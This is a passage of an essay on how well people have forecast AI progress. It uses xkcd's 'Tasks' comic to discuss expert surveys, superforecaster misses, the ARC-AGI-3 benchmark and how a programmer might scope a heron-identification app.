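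Robots have come closer to performing surgery themselves than Erdil's list might suggest, but only in animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a robot on 849 recordings of appendix operations on live rabbits. It then removed the appendix from three of four other rabbits. A surgeon supervised and had to tell the robot which stage of the operation it had reached, because the program meant to identify the stage from the camera had failed. In hospitals, surgeons still control the operation (Nordqvist 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

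Erdil's order has held, though it wasn't a very risky prediction, because AI was already winning maths medals and robots were struggling with laundry when he made it.

The lag may also turn out to be short. Playground ranks robot-control systems, and its analysis *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed rival on those tasks rose 21-fold. The top two systems were general language models, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground suspects that AI companies have been tuning these models for robotics, but can't confirm it. Robots still have far to go. The best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots, and each finished task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Even so, a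 year of no progress followed by a jump is what Narayanan had in mind when he warned against false comfort.

### Reasoning with and without an answer key

Narayanan's doubts about reasoning have held up less well in maths. He wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". AI now produces new results in research maths, which is open-ended in the sense that nobody knows in advance which ideas a proof will need.

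But he also suggested why some fields might be easier than others. A chess program can play millions of games and find out at once who won each one, but nobody can give a program quick, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. Maths is more like chess, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. The results in maths therefore don't show what will happen in law.

A task isn't easy for a machine just because the result is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a dish is in the rack, but the models still couldn't load the dishwasher. They had only five practice runs at each task, though, and a real robot that needed millions would break many plates while learning.

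Erdil's theory and Narayanan's point about feedback both predict that AI will get good at maths before plumbing, so the record so far doesn't show which is right. Management could help decide between them, because their predictions for it differ. Erdil expects AI to take over much of management fairly early, because running a large organisation is a new skill in evolutionary terms and managers differ enormously in how good they are at it. However, he also expects a shortage of training data, and legal and social reasons to keep people in charge. Narayanan's argument suggests that AI will take over management late, since a strategy can take years to succeed or fail and people will still argue about why.

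*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies Erdil's theory to about 19,000 job tasks. It ranks management among the most exposed kinds of work and construction among the least. Schaal had AI models score the tasks from written descriptions of the theory, so the index shows what the theory implies for each job, not what AI has taken over.

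## What the comic can and cannot teach about forecasting AI

Erdil and Narayanan disagree about which kinds of work AI will take over next, and xkcd's "Tasks" can't settle the question. No established AI forecasting method or well-known AI safety argument seems to rest on the comic, and people who cite it by name use it as an illustration. When Willison's tenth-anniversary post appeared on the forum Hacker News, one reader called the comic a good reminder of how much the standard for impressive AI had risen. Another repeated a quip about people who judge computers by human standards and assume that a computer can speak because it can do sums, as a child can do both. By 2024 computers could speak, so the quip was as out of date as the comic's example of checking whether a photo shows a bird.

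Other writers make the comic's point without mentioning it. Some introductions to AI safety, for example, note that computers played chess superbly long before they could recognise a cat. These examples show that the idea is widespread, but not that anyone uses the comic to make forecasts.

### Two opposite lessons

The comic supports two opposing lessons, both true of the same task. The title text shows that a task that sounds like a summer's work can take half a century. The aftermath shows that free software may already do most of a task that sounds like five years' work. Someone who applied the first lesson in 2012 would have expected AlexNet to fail. The second lesson would have led someone in 1966 to expect Papert's summer workers to succeed.

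Neither lesson helps much with a new task, such as building a robot to load any dishwasher. The history of image recognition doesn't show whether, in 2026, that robot is decades away, as image recognition was in 1966, or close to practical, as image recognition was in 2012.

Collecting more stories about tasks that were solved soon after programmers called them virtually impossible wouldn't show how often this happens, because people choose the stories once they know the outcome. Suppose programmers have called 1,000 tasks virtually impossible. If 5% were solved within a year, there would be 50 such stories, and if 60% were, there would be 600. Someone who hears only one story can't tell which percentage is true. To find out, somebody has to write down forecasts for a list of tasks in advance and later check all of them, including the dull ones.

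### Forecasts written down in advance

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about when they expect AI to reach concrete milestones. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the first two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The table gives the year by which the median researcher thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching each milestone. The outcomes are Alexander's, except for the theorems, which AI has proved since he wrote.

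| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top maths journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

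The forecasts that 352 researchers made in 2016 look impressive. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than predicted and six that came later. The one bad miss was the video game Angry Birds, which the researchers had been 90% sure AI would master by the time of his count.

For the researchers who answered the same questions in the summer of 2022, nine milestones came earlier than expected, and none came later or on time. A few had already been reached before the survey, so respondents may have assumed that they were misreading the question. But that can't explain the errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached when it came out about three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. They were also poor at predicting the order in which tasks would be achieved. The correlation between the forecast order and the real one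 was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relation.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because the tasks that sounded moderately hard happened to be achieved about when it guessed. The woman in the comic may likewise be saying "five years" to tell the client that the bird check is hard but not hopeless, and she could have given the same answer in 1990.

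*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the newest published survey round. It came out in October 2025, but the answers are from October 2023. The 2,778 respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. For the 32 tasks repeated from 2022, the forecasts moved one year earlier on average.

The wording of the questions still made a large difference. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Those asked about every occupation gave 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but the people asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. The answers also depended on whether people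 were asked for a year or a probability. For all tasks, people asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 17 years, while the answers of people asked for probabilities by set years implied 34 years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity among the known weaknesses of expert surveys and adds that optimists about the field may be overrepresented. AI Impacts' own *FAQ* recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. It also mentions a 2024 round, with results "coming soon".

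AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, but superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also gave low probabilities to several results that AI went on to achieve. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores AI later achieved on three other tests.

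One event happening after a 2.3% forecast is weak evidence against the forecaster, since about one in 43 such events should happen even when the forecasts are good. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent. Rapid general progress in language models contributed to all of them, so they may be closer to one mistake than four. The superforecasters also weren't pessimistic about all technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

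Forecasters have since raised their expectations, and AI has still exceeded some of them. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's answer as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

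### From under 1% to 79% in eight months

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of small computer games. As with the bird check, people find the task easy and machines found it almost impossible. An agent is given a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need when they first see the game. People can solve every game, but the best model at the launch in March scored 0.51%.

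By July the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). Earlier that year, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) had described the benchmark's games as easy for humans but still hard "for today's AI". That description was accurate, but it gave no indication of how AI would perform a few months later.

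Extending the trend would have helped only someone who guessed its shape correctly. A straight line through the March and July scores gives about 15% for November. But the score had grown fifteenfold in those four months, and another fifteenfold rise would take it past 100%. The second estimate is closer to the actual November score, but two earlier scores aren't enough to tell which curve to use.

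### Three responses

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues for extrapolating trends only for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. He thinks that people who extrapolate to other tasks end up imagining a better version of what AI does now. One of his examples, a 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, closely matches the comic. They wrote that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. The woman in the comic can write a rule for the park but not for the bird, so she concludes that the bird will take years. Neural networks that learn from examples had already made the ability to write rules a bad guide to what computers could do.

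Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that a task is possible and gives an idea of how much computing it requires. AI companies can already afford as much computing as a brain does in 30 years, but they still lack a learning method as good as the brain's, so he asks how much computing it would take to find one.

His upper limit is 10⁴⁵ operations, the most that physics would have allowed evolution to use. His lower limit is what AI developers have used so far, which he puts at 10³⁰ at most. He assumes that each tenfold step between the two is equally likely to bring success. There are 15 steps from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵, and developers will cover three of them if total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030. That gives a 3/15, or 20%, chance of finding the method by then. He halves this because the model may be wrong, then says the real chance should be well above 10%, since companies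 can make up for a worse method by spending more.

This calculation is about human-level AI in general and can't rank individual tasks. For that, Erdil relies on Moravec's paradox, and his theory has a mixed record. He expected AI to master scientific reasoning early, when other researchers were treating scientific skill as protection against automation, and progress in maths has matched his prediction. But the theory also implies that perception should come late, and computers could recognise birds years before they could write an essay. Someone using his method in 2010 might well have predicted that an essay-writing app would come before a bird-recognition app.

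Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that anyone can predict the timing of a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead. He argues that most experts can honestly say "I don't see how to do this" fifty years before a breakthrough, and often still can two years before. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one three years later.

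Yudkowsky concludes that there will be no fire alarm for human-level AI. People often ignore smoke if others in the room stay calm, but they leave when an alarm rings, because then nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects every sign of approaching human-level AI to be like the smoke, open to dispute until the end. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to a book he co-wrote, updates the argument with the Olympiad forecast. It also says the argument shows only that nobody knows AI is far away, not that AI is close.

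The 2022 survey strongly supports this view, since the researchers saw no difference between three months and several years. One of Yudkowsky's anecdotes is less clear-cut. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One chose a high score on a test of ambiguous pronouns, and within months a new program had got much of the way to that score. The other chose a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and robots were still struggling with dishwashers in 2026. So experts do sometimes know that a task is far off, but it would have been hard to tell at the time which answer was safer.

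Narayanan would rather not make predictions at all, because he argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that new capabilities spread so slowly that society can wait until a technology clearly works and still have time to adapt. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and people are only now pushing to ban them. Factories took 40 years to replace steam with electricity. He admits that people often waste this time and then panic.

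Bird recognition left much less time. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and by May 2013 Google's users were searching their own photos with similar technology. A company can put a new model behind an existing search box within months, whereas a driverless taxi service needs cars, depots and permits. Narayanan's advice therefore suits lorry drivers better than people who already work on a screen. It also assumes that the harm grows as more people adopt the technology, as job losses do. Yudkowsky fears that the first sufficiently capable system could do the damage by itself, in which case slow adoption by everyone else wouldn't help.

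In 2014, the client could not have used any of the three approaches to find out that the bird check had become a small job. He needed someone who knew what was already online.

### When the model can do it but the app can't

Willison argued in 2024 that language models had made it harder to tell easy requests from hard ones. Although they are computer programs, they were "terrible at maths" and couldn't reliably look up facts. They also help people with little programming experience build their own software, so more people face this difficulty.

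His example is a user who complained that they couldn't build a Claude Artifact that analysed images. An Artifact is a small app that Anthropic's model Claude writes and displays beside the chat. The user knew that Claude could analyse images, and reasonably expected an app made by Claude to do the same. But Anthropic's security settings stopped the app's code from contacting a language model. This obstacle is unlike either task in the comic. Removing it would take no research, but only Anthropic could do it, and the user would have had trouble even identifying the problem.

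Willison's remark about maths went out of date within ten months, when AI reached gold level at the Olympiad, but his main argument has lasted better. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still finds important gaps. He writes that these are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe than the gaps of 2024, when a user could at least learn a rule such as "don't trust it with sums".

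The software around a model can also matter more than the choice of model. Zeng and colleagues built a system that has a model write its theory of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% without this system and 95% with it. Some of the gain may come from replaying games that went badly and keeping the better score, and developers can study public games in advance. Still, whether Sol could play these games in July depended on the software used with it.

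### Judging a new request

Suppose a client wants an app for a nature reserve. When a visitor photographs a bird, the app should check whether it is a heron and, if so, whether it is the same one that visitors saw last week. The first check is now easy, and the second sounds like a small addition, much as the bird check did in 2014.

The programmer should first ask whether anyone has a method known to work. Rayeed and colleagues found that even programs built to identify individual animals can confuse zebras that look alike, and herons have no stripes to tell them apart. She should therefore look for a demonstration on herons or equally plain animals, because one on zebras isn't enough.

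She also needs several photos of each of many known herons. Ornithologists put coded rings on some birds' legs, and she could use these to match photos of the same bird. She would have to hide the rings during training, or the network might learn to identify birds by their rings and fail on herons without them.

The rings also make it possible to check the app's answers, at least for some birds. This matters more than it used to, because AI can do far more of the work when results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes this for software engineering, and much of this app is ordinary software that an AI agent could write and test. But nobody knows the right answer for a heron without a ring, so mistakes could go unnoticed for years.

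The error rate the client can tolerate depends on how many herons there are. If the app compares each new photo with 200 known birds and has a 1% chance of a false match per comparison, a new heron has an 87% chance of matching at least one of them (1 - 0.99²⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). Reducing that to 5% would require a false match rate of about one in 4,000. Visitors might still enjoy an app that guesses wrong, but a warden couldn't use it to count the population.

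Finally, she should check what the app will have access to. A model that works well in a chat window won't help if the reserve has no phone signal, the app's security settings block the model, or the phone shrinks the photo so much that the heron is unrecognizable.

She could promise that a version for reading the rings will be ready fairly soon, because reading a code from a clear photo is a familiar job. For the other herons, she should ask for a few weeks to test existing methods on photos with the rings hidden, and only then give the client a date.
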